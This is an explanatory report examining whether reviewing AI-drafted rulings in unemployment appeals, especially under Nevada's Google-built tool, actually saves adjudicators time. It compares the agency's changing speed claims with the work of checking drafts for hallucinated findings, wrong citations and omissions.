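# Whether Checking AI-Drafted Rulings Saves Adjudicators Time

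## What goes into a ruling, and what changes when AI writes the draft?

An AI-drafted ruling is a written decision in a legal dispute that a generative AI system composes and an adjudicator then reviews and signs. The adjudicator is the human official who hears or decides the case and is responsible for the result. Agencies that decide claims for public benefits find this method appealing because they issue many similar rulings and often have too few adjudicators. Nevada, for example, has developed a tool that drafts rulings in unemployment appeals, and its officials report large time savings.

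An AI tool can draft a ruling in minutes, but the adjudicator must still check the draft against the evidence in the case, correct it, and deal later with any errors they missed. Whether the tool saves time overall depends on how long that work takes. Most of the evidence on this question is indirect, because no known trial has timed adjudicators checking full AI-drafted rulings line by line.

### An appeal without AI

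Unemployment insurance in the United States pays temporary benefits to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. A worker files a claim, the state agency asks the employer for its account, and an agency employee decides whether the worker earned enough to qualify and why the job ended (Ho, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluation as Due Process*, 2025). Either side can appeal that decision and get a hearing.

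In an invented case under Nevada's rules, a hotel dismisses a cook for missing a Saturday shift without notice, and the agency denies her benefits on the ground of misconduct. Under the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Appeals Handbook* (2018), she has 11 days from the mailing of the denial to appeal in writing. The appeals office must send notice at least seven days before the hearing, which often takes place by telephone. The adjudicator, usually called a referee in these appeals, presides over the hearing, records it, questions the witnesses and lets each side cross-examine the other's.

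The cook's supervisor testifies that she never called in and that he had warned her about attendance in March. The cook testifies that she rang the kitchen at six that morning and was never warned. The hotel submits its attendance policy and an unsigned warning form, and the cook submits a screenshot of her phone's call list. The ruling may rest only on the hearing record, which consists of the testimony, exhibits and filings. The referee also has to fill gaps in the record, because *NRS 612.500* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2021) requires the tribunal to "inquire into and develop all facts bearing on the issues". For example, the referee should ask who answered the kitchen phone if neither side does.

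The U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011) lists six elements of a ruling: the issue, the findings of fact, the reasoning, the conclusions of law, the outcome and the right to appeal further. A finding of fact states what happened, so a summary of testimony does not qualify. For example, "The claimant testified that she called" does not establish whether she called. A finding that the hotel had "previously warned" the cook would also be inadequate, because it omits who gave the warning, when, about what, and whether it was spoken or written.

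The two accounts of the phone call cannot both be true, so the referee has to decide whom to believe. The Nevada Division of Human Resource Management's *Class Specification* for the job requires referees to state why they find one party's evidence more credible. If nothing favors either account, the burden of proof may decide the issue, and in a misconduct case the employer carries it first. The referee then applies Nevada's legal test for misconduct, which requires an element of wrongfulness. *NRS 612.510* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2021) allows the referee to affirm, modify or reverse the denial. The ruling gives written reasons that connect the facts to the outcome, and the referee signs it.

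### Why the reasons must rest on the hearing record

A party can question a witness or answer a document only if the witness or document is part of the hearing. If a ruling relies on anything else, such as a referee's private inquiry or a detail a drafting tool generated without evidence, the parties had no chance to dispute it. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor advises that a decision rest "solely upon matters in the hearing record". Nevada's general law on agency hearings, in chapter 233B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, similarly limits findings to the evidence and "matters officially noticed", which are facts an official may accept without proof after telling the parties.

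Later appeals also depend on the record. Nevada's Board of Review, the next level up, normally considers only the evidence the referee received. If the referee upholds the denial of the cook's claim, the Board may decline to review the case. Few cases go beyond the referee, and under the federal handbook, referees should treat every hearing as the parties' last opportunity.

Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, raised a related worry in Gizmodo's September 2024 article *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. She said a district court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so a fact that an AI tool invented might survive an appeal. According to the federal handbook, however, findings are final in most states only if sufficient evidence in the record supports them, so a finding without such evidence can be challenged.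 But someone has to notice the problem first, and most claimants have no lawyer.

The person who signs a ruling remains responsible for its findings. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award submission for its own tool, says referees keep "full authority and accountability" for the final decision in every case.

### The same appeal with an AI draft

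Suppose the cook's appeal goes through a process like the one Nevada officials described in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The hearing takes place by video call, and software transcribes it. The AI tool uses the transcript to compare the case with earlier ones and with state and federal law, then drafts a recommended decision. The referee verifies the findings and legal citations, revises the draft if they disagree with it, and issues the ruling.

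| Step | Without AI | With an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the hearing | Referee | Referee |
| Transcribing the testimony | Usually nobody, unless there is a further appeal | Software |
| Finding the relevant law | Referee | Tool proposes, referee verifies |
| Weighing evidence and credibility | Referee | Tool may propose, referee decides |
| Composing and formatting | Referee | Tool |
| Checking the draft against the record and the law | Referee rereads own text | Referee checks the tool's text (new) |
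| Correcting the draft | Referee revises own text | Referee corrects the tool's text (new) |
| Signing | Referee | Referee |

When AI writes the draft, the referee does little composing or formatting and less legal research, but checking becomes a different task. The federal handbook already expects hearing officers to review their findings before they issue a decision, but they wrote those findings themselves after weighing the evidence. With an AI draft, the referee has to establish where each sentence came from.

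The adjudicator still has to decide the case, but now does so with a proposed answer already in view. The U.S. Department of Labor advises adjudicators to review the evidence carefully before they begin to write. That review is part of deciding, so it is still needed when AI writes the draft. The transcript also needs care, because it can contain mistakes and it preserves the cook's words without her tone or hesitation. The federal handbook tells adjudicators to consider demeanor, among other things, when they judge a witness.

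Some courts let judges use AI for much less. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted after the press reported that a judge's AI-written decision cited fake cases. Judges there may use AI to revise or translate text they have already written and to find information within a specified set of sources, but not to assess credibility or draft reasons. Under those rules, the referee in the cook's case would still write the ruling, so the possible time savings would be smaller.

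### Why a fluent draft can be wrong

The AI system that writes these drafts is a language model. It produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, based on its instructions and the patterns in its training material. Likely wording can be false in a particular case, so the model can write a fluent statement that the hearing record doesn't support. This error is commonly called a hallucination.

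In the cook's case, a draft might read: "The employer issued a written warning in March, which the claimant signed." The form in the record has no signature, but the sentence would seem plausible in a misconduct ruling because employees often sign such warnings. A draft can also omit something that matters, such as the call list, and then the referee has no false sentence to catch.

Developers try to reduce these errors by having the system retrieve relevant documents and base its text on them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, but errors remain. Gizmodo cited tests by researchers at Yale and Stanford in which commercial legal research tools of this type gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those tools date from 2024 or earlier and were tested on legal questions rather than hearing records, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current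 drafting tool makes errors. Nevada found similar faults when it tried its tool on old appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents in a case. The agency's director said his staff had fixed these faults.

### Three measures of speed

Working time is the minutes staff spend on a case. Turnaround time is the calendar time from the appeal or the hearing to the issued ruling. The disposal rate is the number of cases an office closes in a given period. Federal oversight of state appeals relies on two calendar measures, neither of which records how long anyone worked. "Time lapse" is the age of a case at decision, and "case aging" is the age of the cases still waiting.

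The difference matters because the wait for a ruling can shorten while the time a referee spends on each one stays the same. Suppose a referee spends 210 minutes on each appeal, 60 on the hearing and 150 on the ruling, and so closes 10 appeals in a 35-hour week. With 80 appeals in the queue, a new one takes about eight weeks. The office then introduces AI drafts, and checking and correcting each one takes the same 150 minutes that writing the ruling did. For the next ten weeks, only five new appeals arrive each week instead of ten, so the queue shrinks to 30 and a new appeal takes about three weeks.

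| Measure | Before | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per appeal | 210 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Disposal rate | 10 per week | 10 per week |
| Appeals in the queue | 80 | 30 |
| Turnaround time | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |

Turnaround time has fallen by more than 60 percent, but not because of the AI drafts. The disposal rate can be misleading in a similar way. If the office hired a second referee, it would close 20 appeals a week, but each appeal would still take the same number of minutes.

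Queues can shrink for reasons unrelated to drafting. Nevada's backlog of appeals fell from more than 40,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024. The state's AI tool was still months from launch at that point, according to Gizmodo.

Conversely, working time can fall while turnaround barely changes. In Oregon Employment Appeals Board's *2025-EAB-0260* (2025), a real case about a worker who quit, the agency denied benefits on February 26, 2025, an administrative law judge held the hearing on April 16, and the judge issued the order on April 21. Of those 54 days, 49 passed before the hearing, including however long the claimant took to request one. An instant draft would have saved at most five days. Faster drafting could shorten the wait before the hearing only if judges used the minutes they saved to hear more cases.

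### Who checks the draft

Working time also depends on whether the person checking the draft presided at the hearing. Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of Nevada's employment department, defended quick review to Route Fifty by saying that the referees took part in the hearing, so "they know what they're looking for". His argument has some merit, since the cook's referee may well remember that the warning form had no signature and would stop at a sentence saying it was signed.

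Nevada's referees hear several cases a day and, according to The Nevada Independent, have 30 days to issue a written decision. A referee who opens the draft three weeks and dozens of hearings later may remember little of the case and have to rely mostly on notes.

A reviewer who did not preside has no memory of the hearing and may need to work much like an evaluator in the federal program that scores the quality of appeals. Before scoring a case, the evaluator examines the appeal and the hearing notice, listens to the recording, looks at the exhibits and reads the decision. The U.S. Department of Labor warns that evaluators who are interrupted often have to listen to the recording again. Times measured with presiding referees therefore cannot be assumed to apply in an office where a supervisor or a colleague checks the drafts.

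The law also separates the two roles, especially on credibility. In Massachusetts, the examiner who heard the witnesses is responsible for deciding whom to believe, according to Mass Legal Services' *How Do You Request Review by the Board of Review?* Reviewing bodies elsewhere work from what the first adjudicator collected. Kentucky's commission decides benefit appeals on the record of the referee's hearing, according to Kentucky Career Center's *The Decision*. In Nevada, *NRS 612.515* lets the Board of Review change a referee's findings based on the evidence already submitted or further evidence it orders.

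Nevada's general law on agency hearings also covers cases where most of the officials due to give the final decision have neither heard the case nor read its record. They may not rule against a party until that party has received a proposed decision with reasons and had a chance to object, unless the parties agree in writing to waive that step.

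## What savings have agencies and courts reported, and what did they measure?

Nevada's employment department has given the most detailed public figures known for AI-drafted rulings. Since 2024, its officials have repeatedly said a ruling takes five minutes, but they have not always included the same work in that figure. Some American courts also report that AI drafts save time, usually without giving numbers.

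### Nevada's forecasts in 2024

Nevada started working with Google on the tool in September 2023. On May 23, 2024, Adelina Cooke, who leads AI public policy at Google Cloud, told state legislators that a process which sometimes took multiple hours "can now be completed more expeditiously", according to the Nevada Legislature's *Joint Interim Standing Committee on Commerce and Labor Draft Minutes* (2024). She gave no times and no number of cases. The state did not approve its contract with Google until August, and in September the launch was still months away, so she was probably describing trial runs.

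An appeal could take one employee up to three hours, and the tool might cut that to as little as five minutes, according to figures published in June. American City & County, a trade publication on local government, took the figures from a Nevada newspaper. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits* attributed a slightly different claim to Carl Stanfield, then the agency's information technology administrator. In that version, employees took about three hours on average to write a determination, and the tool would reduce this to five minutes in some cases.

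If three hours was the average, some rulings took much longer and the possible savings were large. The typical saving would be smaller if three hours was the maximum, because most rulings would then have taken less time. Five minutes was the best case in both versions, so officials were comparing an average or a maximum with a minimum. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), an article from a Fordham University law journal, omitted these qualifiers and gave the estimate as three hours to five minutes.

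Before making its forecast, the agency had run dozens of tests on hearing transcripts from appeals of varying complexity, and its director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo that Google had created "a solid product". The published accounts of these tests contain no times and don't show how carefully anyone checked the drafts. Lawyers for claimants doubted from the start that a thorough review could be so short. Fortune (2024) reported on September 12 that the state expected to begin using the tool within months but had not released a precise timeline.

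### The claims of 2025

By May 2025 Stanfield was the agency's chief information officer and was describing the savings in the present tense. "What would take an appeals referee hours, now takes five minutes," he told Route Fifty. He put the AI tool's work at two minutes and the referee's review at three to five, for a total of five to seven. Without the tool, he said, a referee might need 15 minutes to write a very simple determination and up to a day for a case with several witnesses and many exhibits.

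Stanfield's two figures covered different tasks. His account of the old method included going back through the transcripts of a hearing that could last five hours, finding the right law, and writing the decision letter from scratch, while his account of the new method included only reading the draft for errors. He said the review could be short because the referee had been at the hearing, but a referee who writes a ruling unaided was there too, and he still included going back through the transcripts in that case. Part of the saving he described may therefore come from no longer rereading the evidence rather than from faster writing.

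The state also estimated that the tool had made the process four times faster, which is a much smaller gain than Stanfield's. At that rate, a three-hour task would take 45 minutes, not five. Both claims could be true if the state's estimate included the hearing, which AI does not shorten. With a one-hour hearing, for example, the total would fall from 240 minutes to 65, which is nearly four times faster. This explanation is a guess, since neither Stanfield nor the state gave it.

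The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation made its third claim of this period in its 2025 entry for an award from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, where it claimed to have cut turnaround time by "up to 75%". Four times faster and 75 percent less time are the same ratio, so both figures may come from one estimate.

It is hard to tell what the agency measured for the award entry, because it called what seems to be the same result "response time", "decision turnaround time" and "case preparation time". Unlike turnaround time, case preparation time leaves out the time a case spends waiting. The agency also wrote that decisions which once took days or weeks could now be "prepared for final review in minutes", which excludes the time the referee spends checking them. That implies a far larger reduction than 75 percent, which would still leave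 almost two days for a ruling that once took a week.

The entry does not give the number of cases, the baseline average or the method. As further evidence, the agency said it consistently exceeded timeliness benchmarks, but these do not measure working time. The agency attributed the benchmarks to the Department of Justice, though it may have meant the U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees the timeliness of state unemployment appeals. An award entry is also a form of advertising, and nothing in this one indicates that anyone outside the agency checked the 75 percent figure.

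### Still in testing in March 2026

In an article that AP (2026) distributed on March 10, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". The agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and had delayed the launch because accuracy was lower than it wanted. Sewell said it was taking "a lot longer than we thought" to get accurate rulings from the tool.

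This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 claims. Stanfield may have been describing test runs as if they were normal practice, or the agency may have used the tool on a few real appeals without any report of it. The turnaround claim is harder to explain, because staff can time the drafting of a ruling on an old appeal, but the parties already have their ruling, so the test cannot shorten anyone's wait.

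The agency had also changed its estimates. Officials now said that a ruling without AI took from 10 minutes to several hours, depending on the case's complexity, and that the tool could issue one in five minutes. A spokesperson added that human review could take another 10 to 30 minutes. The total would be 15 to 35 minutes, compared with the five to seven that Stanfield had described ten months earlier.

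Even the new estimate may leave out some staff time. Two state workers are to take part in each case, and it is unclear whether the 10 to 30 minutes covers both of them. Sewell had told Gizmodo in 2024 that the agency would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. Stanfield had also described a governance committee that would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to look for hallucinations and bias. None of the agency's per-ruling figures includes any of the time for these investigations or meetings.

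The project's price also rose, from about $1.38 million in the contract approved in 2024 to $2.6 million by March 2026. The agency had spent about $1.1 million of that by then. It had also dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoices because the plan did not deliver the expected benefits, so the agency does sometimes test such promises and act on the result.

### Since the rollout

The agency appears to have started using the tool after March. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote that the agency had rolled it out and mentioned in passing that the review time leaves almost no gain in simple cases. Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) also reported that the agency "began using" AI to help with appeals. Neither article gives a start date, the number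 of rulings issued or the time spent on them, and no timing results from live appeals are known.

State senator Dina Neal said no one had reviewed cases in which the system failed or in which people may have accepted its output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. On August 27, 2026, a legislative committee approved her request to draft a bill on government use of AI. The legislature will take up the bill in the session that begins February 1, 2027. Neal said that if agencies report that everything is fine, she will ask for an audit to confirm it. An audit could supply the missing data on how long referees spend on each draft, but only if someone has recorded those times.

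### How Nevada's figures compare

| Date | Speaker | Measure | Baseline without AI | Figure with AI | In live use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google representative | Time to process an appeal | "Multiple hours" in some cases | None given | No |
| June to September 2024 | Agency officials | Time to write a determination | Three hours, given both as an average and as a maximum | Five minutes in the best case (forecast) | No |
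| May 2025 | Chief information officer | Drafting plus the referee's review | 15 minutes to a day | Two minutes for AI, three to five for review | Described as live, but still in testing ten months later |
| 2025 | Agency's award entry | Called response, turnaround and preparation time | "Days or even weeks" | Up to 75% less | Described as live, but still in testing in March 2026 |
| March 2026 | Agency officials and spokesperson | Drafting, with review counted separately | 10 minutes to several hours | Five minutes for AI, plus 10 to 30 for review | No, tested on old appeals |
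| Since March 2026 | None | None | None | None | Yes, according to press reports |

The agency's five-minute figure included the referee's review in 2025 but not in 2026. Its estimate for the review alone rose from 3–5 minutes to 10–30 minutes. The later estimate is probably better, since the agency gave it after many more months of testing and had no obvious reason to make its own tool look slower. But the agency has not published any measurements to support it.

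The baseline is just as uncertain, because times ranging from 10 minutes to a day could average three hours or 40 minutes. The total saving depends on the mix of simple and complex appeals, which the agency has not published.

The shrinking appeals backlog also does not show that the tool saved time, because at least seven-eighths of the 2023 backlog was gone by September 2024, before the tool's planned launch. Stanfield told Route Fifty in May 2025 that the backlog was "pretty much caught up now", and the article credited the AI project. A larger staff is not an obvious explanation either, since American City & County reported that the agency had complained in July 2024 of "unforeseen staffing shortages" with a "substantial impact" on its operations. The end of the pandemic probably helped by reducing the number of new appeals, though the agency has not published an explanation.

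### The 90 percent accuracy threshold

Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the tool's decision correct. According to The Nevada Independent, the state wanted the actual rate to be somewhat higher. The newspaper did not report what rate the tool had reached.

This threshold affects working time as well as fairness. If the tool only just meets it, 10 of every 100 drafts contain a wrong decision. Nothing marks those 10 drafts, so the referee has to check all 100 to find them.

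The threshold may also miss errors that a referee would have to correct, because it concerns whether the decision is right, and a right decision can include wrong findings. In the invented case of the hotel cook, a draft might correctly uphold the denial of benefits but falsely state that she had signed the warning form. A tester who looked only at the outcome would count that draft as a success, but a referee would still need to find and remove the false statement. A draft with the right outcome could also cite the wrong law or overlook documents, as the tool reportedly did in testing.

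The number of test cases also affects how precisely the agency can measure accuracy. It had run "dozens" of tests by September 2024 and has not published a later total. If workers judged 45 of 50 test decisions correct, the measured rate would be 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 79 and 96 percent. At the lower end, about one draft in five would reach the wrong decision. Testing on old appeals is also complicated because the obvious comparison is with the referee's original ruling, and some of those rulings may have been mistaken.

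### Claims from courts in Florida, Texas and California

Courts that use AI for drafting have published less than Nevada has. For the April Washington Post article *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Wu (2026) interviewed three judges who use AI to help draft rulings or orders. All three said they do not let it decide the case.

Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit Court, is testing AI tools on old and active cases, partly to find out whether they save time. He called the preliminary results "very positive" but reported no time measurements, number of cases or comparison group. His reason for expecting savings was that having a draft "always reduces the time, as opposed to starting from scratch".

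That is plausible for a long and unusual ruling. For routine orders, though, judges and clerks often start from a template, as Wu pointed out. The judge already knows the template's text and mainly has to check the details that someone filled in. An AI tool may phrase each order differently, and then the judge has to read all of it. A fair test in Florida would compare AI drafts with whatever the court's staff used before, which was often a template.

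Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, said his law clerks would spend 30 minutes to an hour on a chronology of events that an AI tool produces "instantaneously". But a chronology is an aid to preparing for a hearing, and it involves no findings or legal reasoning. Rodriguez was also estimating his clerks' time from experience, and his comparison left out the time he takes to review the tool's chronology. If the judge does that review himself, he takes on some of the clerks' work. The court may still benefit, but the judge's own working time could rise.

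Rodriguez sometimes uses AI to draft the ruling itself, but only after he has decided on the judgment and only in areas of law he knows especially well. This should make the draft quick to check, because he already knows what it should contain. He did not say how long this work takes. Any time he saves would also be a poor guide to savings in Nevada, where the tool proposes the outcome as well as the wording.

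The Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot program in March 2026 with Learned Hand, which makes an AI tool for judges. The program will last a year and is limited for now to certain civil motions. Judge Samantha Jessner, who is testing the tool, described using it to find the leading legal authorities on a subject. The court was still evaluating the tool in April and had reported no time savings.

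Figures on how many judges use AI are easier to find than figures on time saved. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, which Rodriguez co-authored, more than 60 percent had used one of a set of popular AI tools at least once in their judicial work, and about 22 percent did so daily or weekly. Learned Hand says trial courts in 10 states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its product. Regular use suggests some judges find the tools helpful, but they could do so without saving any time. The survey also covered all judicial work, not just drafting rulings.

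None of these claims accounts for the time courts and lawyers spend on errors that get through. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to correct court documents that cited nonexistent cases and contained false quotations. They attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases found the mistakes and alerted the judges, and no court would have counted the time they spent checking. Neals later banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers.

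### Closing more cases without AI drafts

Agencies can also cite the number of cases they close, but that number rises for many reasons. For example, Jay Ortis, chief of disability adjudication at the Social Security Administration, wrote to the agency's partners before the August 2026 anniversary of the federal disability insurance program, which the agency runs. He reported in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* that administrative law judges were completing nearly 20 percent more cases per day than a year earlier. Disability examiners, who work on claims at an earlier stage, were clearing 13 percent more per week.

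Ortis did not mention AI, and he gave no cause for either increase. He did explain some of the agency's other results, linking record low waits for a hearing to virtual service, which now accounts for more than 90 percent of hearings, and crediting more than 150,000 expedited decisions to a policy that gives examiners more authority to decide cases themselves. Virtual hearings might also help judges close more cases, for example by reducing travel, but Ortis did not say so. He also did not say whether the 20 percent was per judge or for all judges together. If it was for all judges, hiring more of them would raise it.

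If the agency had introduced AI-drafted rulings in the same year, its officials could easily have credited the AI drafts with the whole increase. The letter is therefore a useful example of how before-and-after comparisons can mislead, although it doesn't establish what caused the rise.

A change in the mix of cases could produce an increase of the same size. Suppose a judge works six hours a day and spends three hours on each complex case and one hour on each simple case. If half the cases are simple, the average case takes two hours and the judge closes three a day. If the share of simple cases rises to two-thirds, the average falls to 100 minutes and the judge closes 3.6 a day, which is 20 percent more, although neither kind of case takes less time than before.

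## What does it take to check a draft against the hearing record?

Nevada's latest estimate is that a referee needs 10 to 30 minutes to review each AI draft, but the agency has not described what the referee does in that time. Reading a short ruling for plausibility takes a few minutes. A full check takes longer because the referee compares each statement with the hearing record and the law, and looks for evidence the draft left out. The extra time depends mainly on how long the hearing was and how well the referee remembers it.

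### The tasks in a full check

The referee has to confirm that each statute or case in the draft exists, applies to this dispute, and means what the draft claims. Looking up a citation is quick, but deciding whether the law applies takes legal judgment. In testing, Nevada's tool cited the wrong state law, an error a referee might have missed by checking only that the law existed.

The referee also traces each finding of fact to testimony or an exhibit and judges whether that evidence is good enough. The U.S. Department of Labor's standard is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate to support the conclusion. In the hotel cook's case, an unsigned warning form is weaker evidence of a warning than a signed one.

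Drafts usually paraphrase witnesses, so the referee has to compare meanings as well as facts. A small change in wording can turn a guess into a certainty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical consultation in which "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the clinician-written note. People make this mistake too, but a referee who writes the paraphrase at least knows which testimony it came from.

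Referees have to check credibility findings differently, by comparing them with their own view of the witnesses. A draft may reach the referee's conclusion about who was credible but give a reason that never occurred to the referee. The referee then has to replace the reason, because the ruling is supposed to explain why the referee accepted one account and rejected the other.

A draft can also omit relevant evidence or arguments. The federal handbook scores omissions separately from unsupported findings. Evaluators use one criterion to judge whether the evidence supports the decision's findings and another to judge whether the decision contains every finding it needs. A decision can meet the first criterion and still fail the second, which counts as failing a critical due process element.

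Finally, the referee confirms that the outcome follows from the findings and the law. The handbook gives the example of a decision that affirms a denial of benefits although its facts and conclusions clearly point to a reversal. The order should also be specific enough for the agency to carry out, for example by giving the date a disqualification begins.

### One paragraph with three errors

Suppose the cook's hearing lasted an hour and the tool produced this paragraph:

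> The claimant did not work her scheduled shift on Saturday, June 14. Although she denies it, her supervisor reminded her on March 21 that good attendance was important. She testified that she called the kitchen at 6 a.m. on June 14, and her phone's call list shows a call to the hotel at that time. The supervisor testified that she never called, and his account is more credible because he was in charge of the kitchen that day. The claimant was therefore absent without notice after a previous warning, which is misconduct.

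The last sentence closely resembles a sample conclusion of law in the federal handbook, which treats absence without proper notice after a warning about attendance as misconduct. A referee who checked only the law and the logic might approve the whole paragraph, even though the hearing record contradicts or undermines it in three places.

| Error in the draft | What the hearing record contains | How the referee can find it |
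|---|---|---|
| Wrong date: March 21 | The warning form has the date March 12 | Open one exhibit and compare the dates |
| Softened paraphrase: the supervisor "reminded" her | "I told her that if she missed one more shift without calling, she was done" | Find the testimony about the warning and compare the wording |
| Omitted statement | The supervisor admitted that he arrived at 7 a.m. and that a dishwasher answers the phone before then | Remember the admission, or go through the testimony again |

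The date matters if warnings expire after 90 days under the hotel's attendance policy, which is also in evidence. The missed shift came 94 days after March 12 but 85 days after March 21, so the wrong date would make an expired warning look current. The referee can find this error quickly if they open the form instead of trusting a plausible date.

The paraphrase takes more work to check. The referee has to find the passage, perhaps by searching the transcript for "March" or "attendance", and then read enough around it to be sure of the meaning. Here the softer wording favors the cook, because a reminder is less serious than a threat of dismissal. It also leaves the "previous warning" in the last sentence without a proper finding to support it.

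The omitted statement is the most important of the three. If the supervisor arrived at seven, he could not know firsthand whether the kitchen phone rang at six. His admission removes the draft's reason for believing him, though it does not prove that anyone took the cook's call. Because the employer has the burden of proof first, the omission could change the outcome.

Nothing in the paragraph leads the referee to that admission. A referee could find it by searching the transcript for "seven", but would only think to search for that word if they already remembered the admission. Correcting the error also takes longer than changing a date, because the referee has to weigh the witnesses' testimony again and may have to rewrite the conclusion.

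### Why omissions set the cost

Checking the facts stated in a draft takes longer as the draft gets longer, while looking for omissions takes longer as the hearing record gets longer. If a one-hour hearing and a five-hour hearing each led to a ruling with 40 factual statements, the adjudicator would have the same number of facts to look up in each case, but the longer hearing would have five times as much testimony to search for anything important the draft left out.

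The systematic way to find omissions is to work from the record to the draft. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for depositions, sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. The prototype uses a language model to list the key facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers, then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in an AI summary. Without such software, a referee would have to go through the entire transcript to make the list.

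The referee also has to decide which missing facts matter, since the U.S. Department of Labor advises against findings that are irrelevant to the outcome. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) similarly argues that detecting omissions in medical summaries requires knowing which facts in the record are important. For referees, the legal issue narrows the search. In the cook's case, referees would look for anything about the warning, the phone call or her reasons for missing the shift.

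No comparable figures are available for AI-drafted rulings, but omissions are common when AI summarizes conversations between doctors and patients. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians examined nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. Medical notes serve a different purpose from rulings, so these rates may not apply to appeals, but both tasks involve condensing a long conversation into a short document. Nevada's tool also failed to draw on all the documents in some test appeals, which could easily cause omissions.

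People can miss omissions even with the source in front of them. In a small test in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI summaries of medical documents alongside the originals and highlighted important sentences that the summaries lacked. For some documents, software also flagged possible omissions, and the clinicians independently highlighted only 52 percent of the flagged sentences. Some of the flags may have been wrong or unimportant, so the remaining 48 percent does not measure how many real omissions the clinicians missed.

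Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted errors in medical notes, and the reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Omissions may therefore be no harder to notice during an ordinary review. But the result doesn't show how long reviewers would need to catch nearly all the errors. To rule out omissions, a reviewer has to reread the full record, which isn't necessary for verifying the stated facts.

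Rulings that people write themselves also leave things out. When Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about 11. Missing facts made up 56 percent of all discrepancies, material and minor. A fair test would therefore compare the omissions that remain after a referee checks an AI draft with those in a ruling the same referee writes unaided, rather than expect the checked draft to omit nothing.

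Software can currently do only part of this search. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI products that write medical notes, concludes that finding such failures is still mainly a human reviewer's job.

### How long it takes to reread a hearing

Stanfield says a hearing in Nevada can last five hours. Ordinary speaking and reading speeds give an estimate of how long it would take to reread the record of one. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. He reports that audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words a minute and that other estimates of speech are similar.

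At 150 words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a transcript of 45,000 words. Reading it at 238 words a minute takes 189 minutes, or a little over three hours.

| Length of hearing | Words spoken | Fast reader (300 a minute) | Average reader (238 a minute) | Slow reader (175 a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9,000 | 30 minutes | 38 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 5 hours | 45,000 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours 17 minutes |

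These times cover one reading of the testimony. They leave out the exhibits, the draft itself, and any comparing or correcting by the referee. Careful reading may also be slower than average. Ronald Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, proposed a speed of 200 words a minute for reading to learn, which would raise the total for a five-hour hearing to 3 hours 45 minutes. Brysbaert, however, found no good evidence that people have separate speeds for different kinds of careful reading. The reading could also take less time, because hearings include pauses, such as when people look for documents, and a real transcript might therefore have fewer than 45,000 words.

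Playing the recording at higher speed would take about as long as reading. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which listeners understood speech well at up to 275 words a minute. At that speed, the five-hour hearing would take about 2 hours 44 minutes. But the evidence is mixed, and Brysbaert cites a study in which comprehension of a formal lecture fell as soon as the researchers sped it up. Poor telephone audio or two people talking at once would make a sped-up recording even harder to follow.

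The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System*, a 2023 request to keep collecting data from the states, also gives an estimate of 3.5 hours for a thorough evaluation of an appeal by someone who did not preside. This overstates the time needed to check only the ruling, because 23 of the 31 scoring criteria concern how the referee ran the hearing. The figure is also an estimate of paperwork burden, not a measurement. But evaluators are asked to record on the scoring form how many minutes they took, so states should already have measured times for such reviews.

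Nevada's estimate of 10 to 30 minutes looks short beside these figures. An average reader would need the full 30 minutes just to read the transcript of a 48-minute hearing, and in 10 minutes could read only 16 minutes of testimony. Ten to 30 minutes could still be enough for a full check if the hearing was short or the referee remembered most of it.

### How much it helps to have presided

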